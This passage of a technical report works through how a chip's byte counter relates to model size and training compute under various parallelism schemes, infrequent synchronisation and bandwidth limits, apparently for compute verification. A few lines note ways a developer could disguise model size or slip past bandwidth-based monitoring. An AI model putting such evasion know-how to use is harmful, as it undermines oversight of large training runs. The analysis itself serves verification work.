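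Full sharding repeats much more of the traffic, because the chips discard the parameters after each pass and have to gather them again for every micro-batch. A step with A micro-batches therefore needs 2A all-gathers. By default, FSDP also reduce-scatters the gradients after every micro-batch. A developer can postpone this with the no_sync option, but each chip then has to store a full set of gradients in the meantime.

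SHARD_GRAD_OP saves more in combination with no_sync, because the chips then also keep the parameters from one micro-batch to the next. The multiples below follow from the rules in PyTorch's documentation, for a large group:

| Settings | Values sent per update | With 8 micro-batches |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharding, gradients combined every time | 3A × P | 24P |
| Full sharding with no_sync | (2A + 1) × P | 17P |
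| SHARD_GRAD_OP, gradients combined every time | 2A × P | 16P |
| SHARD_GRAD_OP with no_sync | 2P | 2P |

With 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a chip can send either 384 or 32 gigabytes for the same update. The combination that sends the least requires each chip to hold all the parameters and gradients, which takes another 32 gigabytes of memory. Zhao and colleagues point to the same trade-off in pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different chips and always works in micro-batches. They suggest keeping the parameters in memory there too, because full sharding would gather them for every micro-batch.

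With gradient accumulation, the number of chips also affects each chip's traffic indirectly. If a developer doubles the number of chips but keeps the total batch and the micro-batches the same size, each chip processes half as many micro-batches. With full sharding, going from 8 micro-batches to 4 would cut a chip's traffic per update from 24P to 12P. But halving the total batch without adding chips would cut it by the same amount.

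### Hybrid sharding

The ring's delay, which grows with the number of chips, also slows the all-gathers and reduce-scatters of full sharding. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes a PyTorch package for training language models, adding chips stops being worthwhile beyond some point.

Hybrid sharding splits each copy of the model across a small group of chips. The developer chooses the number of chips in each group, S, and the number of groups, R, so the total number of chips is N = S × R. PyTorch's hybrid setting normally makes each server one group, so S is often 8.

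Within a group, the chips follow the stage 3 pattern. Two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter cost each chip

3P(S − 1)/S values.

The reduce-scatter leaves each chip with P/S gradients, but these are sums over its own group only. The chip therefore runs an all-reduce with the chips that hold the same piece in the other groups, which costs another

2(P/S)(R − 1)/R values.

For 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes and groups of eight, the two parts are:

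| Groups (R) | Total chips (N) | Sent inside the group | Sent between groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 42 GB | 2 GB | 21 |
| 8 | 64 | 42 GB | 3.5 GB | 12 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 42 GB | 3.97 GB | 10.6 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 42 GB | 3.998 GB | 10.5 |

If every group is one server, separate counters would record about ten times as many bytes on the links inside the server as on the network. This ratio depends mostly on the group size, S. As the number of groups, R, grows, the ratio approaches 1.5(S − 1), so it could distinguish 2 groups from 128 but not 128 from 2,048. The ratio also depends on precision, and would be about 7 with 4-byte gradients.

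Zhao and colleagues compare the traffic each chip sends to other servers. With eight chips per server, their formulas give about 0.25M for hybrid sharding, 2M for plain data parallelism and 3M for full sharding. The last two figures assume that a chip sends everything to another server. In a ring that visits all eight chips of a server before moving to the next, only one link in eight leaves the server, so the average per chip is about 0.25M for plain data parallelism and 0.375M for full sharding. A network counter would then show about the same average for hybrid sharding as for the ordinary all-reduce of plain data parallelism. A counter inside the server would show 2.625M for hybrid sharding and about 1.75M for the all-reduce.

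A mixture-of-experts model can be sharded over groups of two different sizes. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes software that shards the layers every token passes through over the whole data-parallel group, but shards each expert over only the smaller set of chips assigned to it. The total bytes a chip sends is then the sum of two amounts, each calculated from its own parameter count and group size.

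### Measured volumes

Anthony, Michalowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models*, compared the formulas with logs from training runs on Frontier. They used DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for ZeRO, to train models with 19 million, 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters and to record the type and size of each operation. They predicted 2P(N − 1)/N values for stages 1 and 2 and 3P(N − 1)/N for stage 3. The logged volumes agreed well with these predictions for all four models.

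The comparison supports the multiples of 2 and 3 better than it supports the claim about N. Anthony and colleagues ran every model except the largest on a single server, which has eight dies, for the breakdown by stage. The logs also came from the training software, not from counters on the links. At stages 1 and 2, all-reduces accounted for much of the traffic, although the theory calls for separate reduce-scatters and all-gathers.

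In another test, Anthony and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 16 dies and varied the length of the text sequences from 512 tokens to at least 4,096. The all-gather volume stayed the same, as the formulas predict, because the size of the parameters and gradients doesn't depend on how much text a chip processes between updates.

A more recent measurement isolates the two all-gathers of stage 3. *FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic between two servers with eight GPUs each during the fine-tuning of a language model with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, here less than 1 percent of the total. This leaves few gradients to combine, so stage 3 should send about 2P instead of 3P. Park and colleagues measured 110.25 gigabytes in the forward pass and 103.48 in the backward pass, which confirms that the second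 all-gather is about as large as the first. They don't say which of their models they tested, so the result checks the proportions but not the absolute volume.

Park and colleagues then changed how the software handled the parameters on the same 16 GPUs. Traffic between the servers fell from 213.73 gigabytes per step to 108.28 when each server kept a copy of the parameters in its main memory after the forward pass. It fell to 0.16 gigabytes when the servers also kept the frozen parameters from one step to the next.

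## Working back from bytes to model size

The number of chips in the synchronising group barely affects how much each one sends, so someone who doesn't know N can still use a byte counter to estimate the size of the model. Rearranging the formulas for all-reduce and sharding gives

P = bytes sent per step / (k × s),

where s is the number of bytes per value and k is the number of times per step that the chip sends the equivalent of all the model's values. In a large group, k is about 2 for a ring all-reduce and for ZeRO stages 1 and 2, and about 3 for full sharding. These round figures leave out the factor (N − 1)/N, which makes the estimate too low by 12.5 percent in a group of 8 chips and by 1 percent in a group of 100.

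The counter measures only bytes, so calculating bytes per step also requires knowing where one step ends and the next begins.

### Finding the steps

In plain data parallelism, a chip spends most of a step on arithmetic and sends its gradients in a burst near the end. Suppose the chip's count of bytes sent stays flat for 20 seconds, rises by 280 gigabytes over the next 10, and then repeats the pattern. Each repetition is one training step, so the chip sends 280 gigabytes per step. The readings have to be closer together than the bursts, because with one reading per minute the count would rise by 560 gigabytes each time, which could mean one large step or two smaller ones.

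Some steps are much shorter. When Avesani and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on seven servers with one GPU each, a step took 1.39 seconds, including 0.34 seconds for the all-reduce. Ten readings per second would be enough to separate the bursts. The regular rhythm also appears in simulations of larger clusters, according to *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026).

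*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found steps automatically on a commercial training platform whose operator couldn't see its customers' settings. Gaps between transfers are much longer between steps than within one, so LLMPrism marks a new step wherever a statistical test finds a change in the gaps. On a job with 1,024 GPUs, its timeline was within 0.3 percent of the one from PyTorch's profiler. LLMPrism gets the sender, receiver and size of each transfer from network switches, while a frequently sampled byte counter provides only the timing. Timing alone should be enough to find steps in plain data parallelism, but it is less reliable when other traffic fills the gaps.

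Full sharding adds parameter traffic that repeats for every micro-batch in a step. Someone who assumed that a step had one micro-batch when it had eight would overestimate the model's size eightfold.

If the owner keeps only a cumulative total, the steps are lost altogether:

total bytes = k × s × P × number of synchronisations.

If the chip sends 4 bytes per parameter at each synchronisation, a total of 28 petabytes could come from a model with 70 billion parameters that synchronised 100,000 times, or from one with 7 billion parameters that synchronised a million times. Knowing that the run lasted 30 days doesn't distinguish the two, since the chip could have sent 280 gigabytes every 26 seconds or 28 gigabytes every 2.6 seconds. The reader needs the number of synchronisations from another source, such as the developer's training log.

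### Four models that fit 280 gigabytes

Even with the steps separated, 280 gigabytes per step fits models of very different sizes:

| k | s | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 byte | All-reduce of 1-byte gradients | 140 billion |
| 2 | 2 bytes | All-reduce of 2-byte gradients | 70 billion |
| 3 | 2 bytes | Full sharding with 2-byte values | 46.7 billion |
| 2 | 4 bytes | All-reduce of 4-byte gradients | 35 billion |

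The model-size estimate depends only on the product k × s, the number of bytes sent per parameter. If stage 2 and full sharding both send 6 bytes per parameter, both give an estimate of 46.7 billion parameters, so the reader doesn't need to know which one the developer used.

The most direct way to choose between the four sizes is to check the training software's settings, which specify both the sharding and the precision. Without those settings, the timing of the traffic can help determine k, but not s. A chip that uses plain all-reduce sends no gradients during the forward pass, while a fully sharded one sends about a third of its bytes then.

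Memory capacity can rule out some candidates. An 80-gigabyte chip can't hold all the parameters of the 70-billion model, which take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, or those of the larger 140-billion model. The 35-billion model would need 140 gigabytes just for its 4-byte gradients. If each chip works on the whole model and keeps its data in its own memory, full sharding is the only remaining option. The model then has 46.7 billion parameters, or 35 billion if the chips send gradients at 4 bytes and parameters at 2. On a 200-gigabyte chip, the 70-billion model would also be possible under stage 2.

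A developer's description of the model provides another check. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give a formula for the parameter count of a standard dense language model. Its main term is

P ≈ 12 × layers × h²,

where h, the hidden size, is the number of values that represent one token between layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a hidden size of 12,288, which gives 174 billion, close to its actual 175 billion. At 4 bytes per parameter, a chip training it with plain data parallelism would send 700 gigabytes per step. A reading of 280 would mean that the description or the assumed settings were wrong.

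If the switches do the summing, k falls to about 1, so 280 gigabytes at 2 bytes per value again means 140 billion parameters. In a single binary tree, k ranges from 1 to 3, depending on the chip's position. If the developer compresses the gradients and the reader doesn't know it, the estimate will be too low.

### Payload and wire bytes

The formula uses the payload, but a counter on a physical link may also include the data that chips add to deliver it. NCCL has three protocols for sending data, and Hu and colleagues describe what each one adds:

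| Protocol | Data and flags | Bytes sent per byte of data | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Large blocks of data without flags | About 1 | Nearly all |
| LL128 | 120 bytes of data, 8 of flags | 1.067 | About 95 percent |
| LL | 4 bytes of data, 4 of flags | 2 | 25 to 50 percent |

A flag shows the receiving chip that the data next to it has arrived, so the chip can use small pieces immediately, which reduces the delay. The Simple protocol makes the receiver wait for a whole block, which adds relatively little time when the block is large. NCCL therefore normally uses Simple for large transfers and the other two for small ones, so most gradient traffic is sent without flags.

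An operator can override this choice with the NCCL_PROTO setting. If all 280 gigabytes went through LL, only 140 would be data, and a 35-billion-parameter model with 2-byte gradients would look like one with 70 billion. Disguising the model this way would slow the transfer, because 280 gigabytes take about 11 seconds to send at 25 gigabytes per second but would take 22 to 45 seconds at LL's lower speed.

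The links also add overhead. Avesani and colleagues put it at roughly 5 to 10 percent of the payload for large transfers over PCIe, and at a few percent for the usual networks between servers. NVLink's overhead is harder to establish because its design is proprietary. If the 280 gigabytes include PCIe overhead, the payload is between 255 and 267 gigabytes, and the estimate falls from 70 billion parameters to between 64 and 67 billion. This correction is small compared with the fourfold range from k and s.

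### When each chip holds only a slice

So far the chip has synchronised gradients for the whole model. Under model parallelism it does so only for its own slice. Suppose a developer splits a model with 400 billion parameters 8 ways by tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among several chips, and 16 ways by pipeline parallelism. One replica then occupies 128 chips, and each holds

400 billion / (8 × 16) ≈ 3.1 billion parameters.

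With 2-byte gradients and many replicas, a chip sends about 12.5 gigabytes of gradients per step. From this, the formula correctly gives 3.1 billion parameters for the chip's share of the model, but the whole model is 128 times larger.

Narayanan and colleagues trained ten models on 80-gigabyte A100 chips, with sizes from 1.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The table shows four of them, with the gradient traffic calculated for a ring and 2-byte gradients:

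| Model | Chips in the run | Chips per replica | Parameters per chip | Gradients sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 32 | 1 | 1.7 billion | 6.6 GB |
| 18.4 billion | 256 | 8 | 2.3 billion | 8.9 GB |
| 145.6 billion | 1,536 | 64 | 2.3 billion | 8.7 GB |
| 1,008 billion | 3,072 | 512 | 2.0 billion | 6.6 GB |

A chip would send the same 6.6 gigabytes of gradients for the smallest model and for one almost 600 times as large. This follows from Narayanan and colleagues' advice to split a model just enough for it to fit in memory and to use any further chips for more replicas. All ten models therefore have between 1.7 and 2.4 billion parameters per chip. Under this policy, the size of each chip's slice of the model depends much more on the chip's memory than on the size of the model.

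To recover the full size, the reader has to multiply one chip's slice by the number of chips per replica, a number the gradient bytes don't contain. The result is exact only if all slices are equal. In one of Avesani and colleagues' examples, a 12-layer model runs on eight pipeline stages, four with two layers and four with one, because the first and last stages also handle the vocabulary. Multiplying one chip's layers by eight gives 16 or 8 layers, depending on the chip, instead of 12.

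### Activation traffic

Chips that share a replica also exchange activations, the intermediate results that pass from one operation to the next. The amount depends on T, the number of tokens one replica processes per step.

In tensor parallelism, w chips work on the same tokens, each with its own part of a layer. They have to add up their partial results with an all-reduce, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each all-reduce covers T × h values over the course of a step, so the four together cost each chip

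8 × T × h × (w − 1)/w values per layer.

A chip with six layers sends six times as much as a chip with one. Developers often save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them before the backward pass, which repeats two of the all-reduces. Anthony and colleagues therefore count six all-reduces per layer, so the 8 becomes 12.

In pipeline parallelism, a chip sends activations to the next stage and their gradients back to the previous one. In the simplest schedule, a chip in the middle of the pipeline sends

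2 × T × h values,

and a chip at either end sends half of that. Splitting the batch into micro-batches changes the timing of these transfers but not their total size.

Neither formula contains P. A larger model usually has a larger hidden size, which adds some traffic, but doubling the tokens always doubles the activations. In Anthony and colleagues' test on Frontier, each doubling of text length roughly doubled the volume that chips sent and received under tensor and pipeline parallelism. They also measured more tensor-parallel traffic than their formula predicted and suspected that DeepSpeed, their training software, caused the excess.

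One of Narayanan and colleagues' models shows how these amounts mix in the count. It has 310 billion parameters, 96 layers and a hidden size of 16,384, and each replica is split 8 ways by tensor and 16 ways by pipeline. There were 15 replicas, each processing 294,912 tokens per step. At 2 bytes per value and without recomputation, the formulas give these totals for a chip in the middle of the pipeline:

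| Traffic sent per step | 294,912 tokens | Twice as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 9 GB | 9 GB |
| Pipeline activations | 19 GB | 39 GB |
| Tensor activations | 406 GB | 812 GB |
| Total | 434 GB | 859 GB |

Dividing the totals by 4 bytes gives 109 billion parameters in one case and 215 billion in the other. Neither estimate matches the model's 310 billion or the slice's 2.4 billion, and the second is nearly double the first although the model hasn't changed.

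Separate counters for separate links would help a great deal. Tensor parallelism needs so much bandwidth that developers usually keep it inside one server, so its traffic doesn't reach the network. Narayanan and colleagues also cut the pipeline traffic between servers. Each of the eight chips sends a different eighth of the activations, and the receiving chips then share them among themselves. In the example, a chip would send 9 gigabytes of gradients and 2.4 gigabytes of activations over the network. The formula then gives 2.9 billion parameters, fairly close to the true slice of 2.4 billion. The estimate is less accurate if the developer gives each chip several separate groups of layers, a schedule that reduces idle time but sends activations between chips more often.

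Jiang and colleagues separated pipeline from gradient traffic on the network by transfer size. Pipeline transfers between two chips are all the same size, while gradient transfers come in several sizes. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of data was enough to classify 96 percent of the pairs of communicating chips correctly, and cross-checking the pairs against one another raised this to 100 percent. A running total on one chip doesn't record the size and destination of each transfer, which the method relies on, or the data from other chips that the cross-check also needs.

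### Total and active parameters

Even a correct parameter count can be misleading for mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active for any one token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). The router chooses 16 of 896 experts for each token.

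Different tokens in a batch use different experts, so the chips have to synchronise gradients for all the experts. Gradient traffic therefore scales with the total number of parameters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* explains that compute scales with the number of active parameters. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would produce the same gradient traffic as Kimi K3 but need 27 times as much arithmetic per token.

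The difference can decide whether a model seems to cross a legal threshold. The developer's report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active ones and 15.5 trillion tokens of initial training. The two parameter counts lead to very different estimates of training compute:

- With active parameters, 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
- With total parameters, 6 × 1 trillion × 15.5 trillion = 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

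The correct figure, based on active parameters, is less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Someone who inferred the total parameter count from a byte counter and put it into the formula would place the model at nine times the threshold.

Developers usually spread the experts over several chips (expert parallelism) and keep a copy of the layer's other parameters on each of those chips. This makes it harder to estimate the model's size from one chip's slice. The dimensions in Kimi K3's model card, *Kimi K3*, imply that the experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters and the rest of the model about 55 billion, if each expert has the usual three weight matrices. If a developer splits the model into 16 pipeline stages and spreads the experts in each stage over 64 chips, each chip holds about 2.7 billion expert parameters and 3.5 billion others. Multiplying this slice of 6.1 billion by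 the 1,024 chips in a replica gives 6.3 trillion parameters, more than twice the true size, because it counts the non-expert parameters 64 times.

Expert parallelism also adds traffic of its own, since tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back again. For each layer with experts, a chip sends about

4 × K × h × (w − 1)/w values per token,

where K is the number of experts per token and w is now the number of chips that share the experts. The 4 covers the trip there and back in both the forward and the backward pass. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, with 32,768 tokens per chip, eight chips and one expert per token, this comes to 175 megabytes per layer. With 16 experts per token it would be 2.8 gigabytes. The formula assumes that the router uses all experts equally. In practice the load varies, so this part of the traffic can change from step to step while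 the gradient traffic stays the same.

The following table covers the main set-ups, for a counter that includes all of a chip's links unless stated otherwise:

| Set-up | What the bytes per step give | What the reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism, ZeRO stages 1 and 2 | Full model size | k and s |
| Full sharding | Full model size | k, s and the number of micro-batches |
| Pipeline parallelism | Mixture of a slice and activations | Tokens per step, hidden size and number of stages |
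| Tensor and pipeline parallelism | Mixture, often mostly activations | The same, plus layers per chip and chips per layer |
| Tensor and pipeline parallelism, network links only | Mostly a slice | Chips per replica and an estimate of the pipeline traffic |
| Mixture of experts with full sharding only | Full size in total parameters | Active parameters, to estimate compute |
| Mixture of experts with expert parallelism | Mixture of a slice and routed tokens | Placement of the experts, experts per token and tokens per step |

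## Why the same byte count fits very different amounts of compute

Even someone who knows the model's exact size and the number of training steps can't work out the training compute from one chip's byte count. Compute also depends on how much text all the chips together process in each step, which the counter doesn't record.

In the simplest case, every chip works on the whole model and synchronises once per step. Over n steps it sends

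bytes sent per chip = k × s × P × n,

leaving out the factor (N − 1)/N. The training compute of a dense model is about 6 × P × D. If each of N chips processes T tokens per step, the whole run processes D = n × T × N tokens, so

training compute = 6 × P × n × T × N.

P and n appear in both formulas, but T and N appear only in the one for compute. Dividing compute by bytes gives

training compute / bytes sent per chip = 6 × T × N / (k × s).

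T × N is the global batch, the number of tokens the whole cluster processes in one step. If the global batch doubles, each byte in the chip's record corresponds to twice as much arithmetic.

P and n cancel out, so being unable to separate model size from the number of steps is less of a problem when estimating compute. With a global batch of 8.4 million tokens, the 70-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models that could each produce 28 petabytes of traffic would both need 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who knew the global batch, k and s could therefore convert a dense model's byte total directly into compute without knowing its size or number of steps, but the byte counter doesn't record the global batch.

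A chip performs 6 × P × n × T arithmetic operations, so its operation counter and byte counter together give T, but not the number of chips.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on two clusters

One example is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained for 300,000 steps with full sharding at 2 bytes per value. Each chip processes 8,192 tokens per step in a single micro-batch and runs at 400 trillion operations per second (400 TFLOP/s).

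With full sharding, a chip sends the equivalent of all the parameters three times per step:

3 × 2 bytes × 70 billion = 420 gigabytes.

Over 300,000 steps that adds up to 126 petabytes. The chip's arithmetic in one step is

6 × 70 billion × 8,192 ≈ 3.44 × 10^15 FLOP,

which takes 8.6 seconds at 400 TFLOP/s. If the chip sends its data while it calculates, the run lasts about 30 days.

None of these figures depends on the number of chips, apart from the small factor (N − 1)/N. The table includes that factor and compares a run on 1,024 chips with one on 16,384:

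| | 1,024 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by one chip per step | 419.59 GB | 419.97 GB |
| Sent by one chip over the run | 125.88 PB | 125.99 PB |
| Arithmetic on one chip | 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Duration | 30 days | 30 days |
| Global batch | 8.4 million tokens | 134 million tokens |
| Tokens in the whole run | 2.5 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.69 × 10^25 FLOP |

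The larger run uses 16 times as much compute as the smaller one and passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the smaller run reaches about a tenth of it. With these settings, a run reaches the threshold at about 9,700 chips. Yet the records of one chip from each run differ by less than 0.1 percent in bytes and are identical in arithmetic and duration.

That last 0.1 percent is not a reliable guide to the size of the cluster, because other things can change the byte count by as much or more. A model with 64 million more parameters would change it by the same amount, and so would a crash that forced the smaller run to repeat 275 steps, about 40 minutes of work. Link overhead, at a few percent, is far larger.

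The speed in the example is realistic but on the high side. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports 400 TFLOP/s per chip for Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 325 and 257 TFLOP/s in two stages of training a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 servers. At 257 TFLOP/s, the example would take 46 days instead of 30, with the same bytes and compute.

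The global batch of 134 million tokens is harder to match with a real training run. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from South Korea's SK Telecom, describes a batch of about 75 million tokens, which is already very large. But the example also works with a smaller batch. On 8,192 chips, the global batch would be 67 million tokens and the run would need 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still eight times as much as on 1,024 chips.

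### Runs that add chips and enlarge the batch

In the example, the larger cluster gives every chip the same amount of work per step, so the global batch grows with the number of chips. Engineers call this weak scaling. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, tested it at Nvidia on a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. Each chip processed one sequence of about 8,000 tokens per step:

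| Chips | Sequences per step | Speed of one chip | Speed of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,079 TFLOP/s | 4.42 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 1,084 TFLOP/s | 8.88 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| 12,288 | 12,288 | 1,060 TFLOP/s | 13.03 × 10^18 FLOP/s |

The largest cluster did almost three times as much arithmetic per second as the smallest, but each chip worked at nearly the same speed, so a step took nearly the same time. Fan and colleagues split the model over groups of fixed size and used the extra chips for more copies of the model. They measured speed and not bytes, but by calculation from the formulas for hybrid sharding, each chip's parameter and gradient traffic would rise by only about 1 percent between 4,096 and 12,288 chips.

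A similar change can happen in the middle of a training run. Apertus is an open language model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. After the first 4.4 trillion tokens, its developers doubled both the number of servers and the global batch for the 70-billion-parameter version, according to *Apertus* (2025). The batch rose from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens, and training continued to 15 trillion tokens in total. These figures imply the following:

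| Part of the run | Steps | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| First 4.4 trillion tokens | 525,000 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Remaining 10.6 trillion tokens | 632,000 | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The later part used 2.4 times as much compute as the earlier one, but only 20 percent more steps. If the developers kept the same split of the model across chips, a chip used from start to finish sent about 20 percent more gradient bytes in the later part. A reader who assumed that compute grew in proportion to those bytes would estimate only about half the compute that the later part actually used.

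Developers may have practical reasons for such changes. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) explains that the Apertus team adjusted the number of model copies to the servers available in each phase. The supercomputing centre sometimes moved servers from other work so that the team could meet its release deadlines.

### Runs that add chips and keep the batch

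A developer can also use more chips without using more total compute, by dividing the same global batch among them. This is called strong scaling. Each chip then does less work per step, and the run finishes sooner.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists settings for the 405-billion-parameter model at two cluster sizes. On 8,192 chips, there were 64 replicas, each processing 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. On 16,384 chips, there were 128 replicas, each processing 16 sequences of the same length. Both settings used 128 chips per replica and processed 16.8 million tokens per step.

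Each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters. The chips gathered the parameters once per step and kept them for the backward pass, and they combined gradients at 4 bytes per value. With 2-byte parameters, that makes 6 bytes per parameter. The traffic formulas from the earlier sections then give these approximate figures for one chip and one step:

| | 8,192 chips | 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients sent | 18.7 GB | 18.8 GB |
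| Tensor activations sent | 474 GB | 237 GB |
| Arithmetic on one chip | 5.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP |
| Reported speed | 430 TFLOP/s | 400 TFLOP/s |
| Time per step | 11.6 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Arithmetic on all chips | 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP |

The parameter and gradient bytes stay level because the number of parameters per chip doesn't change. A change in the training software could still have increased them. Chu and colleagues explain that Meta used ZeRO stage 1 when a replica had at least twice as many sequences as pipeline stages, and stage 2 when it had fewer. The 16,384-chip setting falls under stage 2, which can require extra reduce-scatters, but Meta avoided them by finishing all the forward passes before starting the backward passes.

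If Meta had used only one of these settings for the whole run, the reported budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have required about 930,000 steps. On either cluster, each chip would have sent about 17.5 petabytes of parameters and gradients. Training would have taken about 125 days on 8,192 chips and about 67 days on 16,384.

A counter that covers all of a chip's links would record less traffic on the larger cluster. Each replica there processes half as many tokens, which halves the activation traffic that makes up most of the total. Someone might conclude that the model had become smaller or that the developer was training less, although the compute per step hadn't changed.

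*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) predicts the same pattern for a model with 145 billion parameters. With a fixed global batch, training takes 123 days with 4 replicas, 63 days with 8, and about 12 days with 60. Adding more replicas beyond that helps little, because each one has too little work to keep its chips busy, while the communication time stays nearly constant.

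The exception is full sharding with several micro-batches. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, includes a test of a fully sharded 7-billion-parameter model on 16 to 256 chips. Each chip ran 32 micro-batches per step on the smallest cluster and 2 on the largest. If the software repeats all the traffic for each micro-batch, at 2 bytes per value, a chip sends about 1,260 gigabytes per step on the smallest cluster and 84 on the largest. The cluster's total arithmetic per step is the same in both cases if the micro-batches are the same size.

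### Same compute, fewer synchronisations

A developer who adds chips and enlarges the batch can also stop training after the same amount of text. The compute then stays the same, but the run has fewer steps, so each chip sends fewer bytes.

*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) gives a small example in which one pass through the training data took 15,420 steps on 4 chips, 7,710 on 8 and 3,854 on 16. All three runs used about 84 chip-hours and ended with almost the same error. The total arithmetic was therefore nearly the same, but each chip in the 16-chip run synchronised only a quarter as many times as each chip in the 4-chip run.

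For the 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the chips from 1,024 to 2,048 could have any of these results:

| Change | Steps | Duration | Sent by one chip | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1,024 chips) | 300,000 | 30 days | 126 PB | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Twice the chips and batch, same steps | 300,000 | 30 days | 126 PB | 2.11 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Twice the chips, same batch and steps | 300,000 | 15 days | 126 PB | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP |
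| Twice the chips and batch, half the steps | 150,000 | 15 days | 63 PB | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP |

A chip's counter can show 126 petabytes after runs that used different amounts of compute. It can also show either 126 or 63 petabytes for the same amount of compute. Knowing a run's duration only partly helps to determine its compute, because the original run and the one with twice the compute both last 30 days.

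Actual runs can fall between these cases. SK Telecom started training A.X K1 on 1,024 chips and expanded to 1,536 after several days because training was slower than planned. The number of chips rose by 50 percent, but the global batch rose by only 12.5 percent, from 16,384 sequences to 18,432, and compute per step rose in proportion to the batch. Neither increase would be visible in a single chip's gradient bytes, as long as the chip kept the same slice of the model.

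### Synchronising every 500 steps

The cases so far include a synchronisation in every training step. Some methods let each copy of the model train by itself for many steps before the copies exchange results. DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023) is the best-known example. The copies' weights diverge between synchronisations, so the result differs from that of ordinary data parallelism, but each step's arithmetic is much the same.

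Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested how this affects network traffic. They wanted to know whether limiting the bandwidth between servers could prevent large training runs while still allowing inference (running a finished model). Their cluster had two servers, each with two A100 chips, and a single network link between the servers. A program on each server recorded the bytes sent and received every 15 seconds.

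They first trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, with full sharding across all four chips. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. They then used finished models to answer questions and generate images and videos. Answering questions produced only about 10 kilobytes per second, and even image generation peaked at around 700. In one comparison, training sent about 100,000 times as much data as inference.

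However, the inference tests used models small enough to run inside one server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that companies often spread a model over dozens of chips in many servers, which adds traffic between the servers.

The DiLoCo test compared two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. In the ordinary version, all four chips exchanged data at every step. In the DiLoCo version, each server trained its own copy and the two servers synchronised every 500 steps. The total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Instead of a steady 2 gigabytes per second, there were long periods without traffic and occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 gigabytes per second.

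This is good evidence that network traffic depends on the number of synchronisations, not the amount of arithmetic. The chips still ran forward and backward passes at every step, but about 99 percent of the traffic between servers disappeared. The exact ratio is less informative because the test was so short. Exchanging 8 billion values once takes 16 gigabytes in each direction at 2 bytes per value, or 32 at 4 bytes, so 100 gigabytes covers only a handful of synchronisations, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio noticeably.

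The measured drop in traffic also depends on where the counter is. In the DiLoCo version, the two chips in each server still shared one copy of the model with full sharding. The formula for full sharding, at 2 bytes per value and with one micro-batch, gives 36 gigabytes sent per chip per step in a group of four and 24 in a group of two. A counter on all of a chip's links would therefore show a drop of about a third, while the network counter showed a drop of 99 percent.

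Infrequent synchronisation adds another unknown to an estimate of compute. If the copies synchronise every 500 steps and the reader takes each burst of network traffic for one ordinary step, the estimate will be 500 times too low, even with the correct model size and global batch. The time between bursts might make the reader suspect this, but a slow step with a very large batch could look similar.

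Sarbakysh and Moskvin could still tell that the servers were training, because the bursts were far above the level of inference traffic. The DiLoCo run easily exceeded their alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second. Traffic can thus help show that training is taking place without showing how much. They also note that a developer could get around a bandwidth limit by training for longer, although they expect a strict limit would make this impractically slow.

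### Estimating compute from power and traffic

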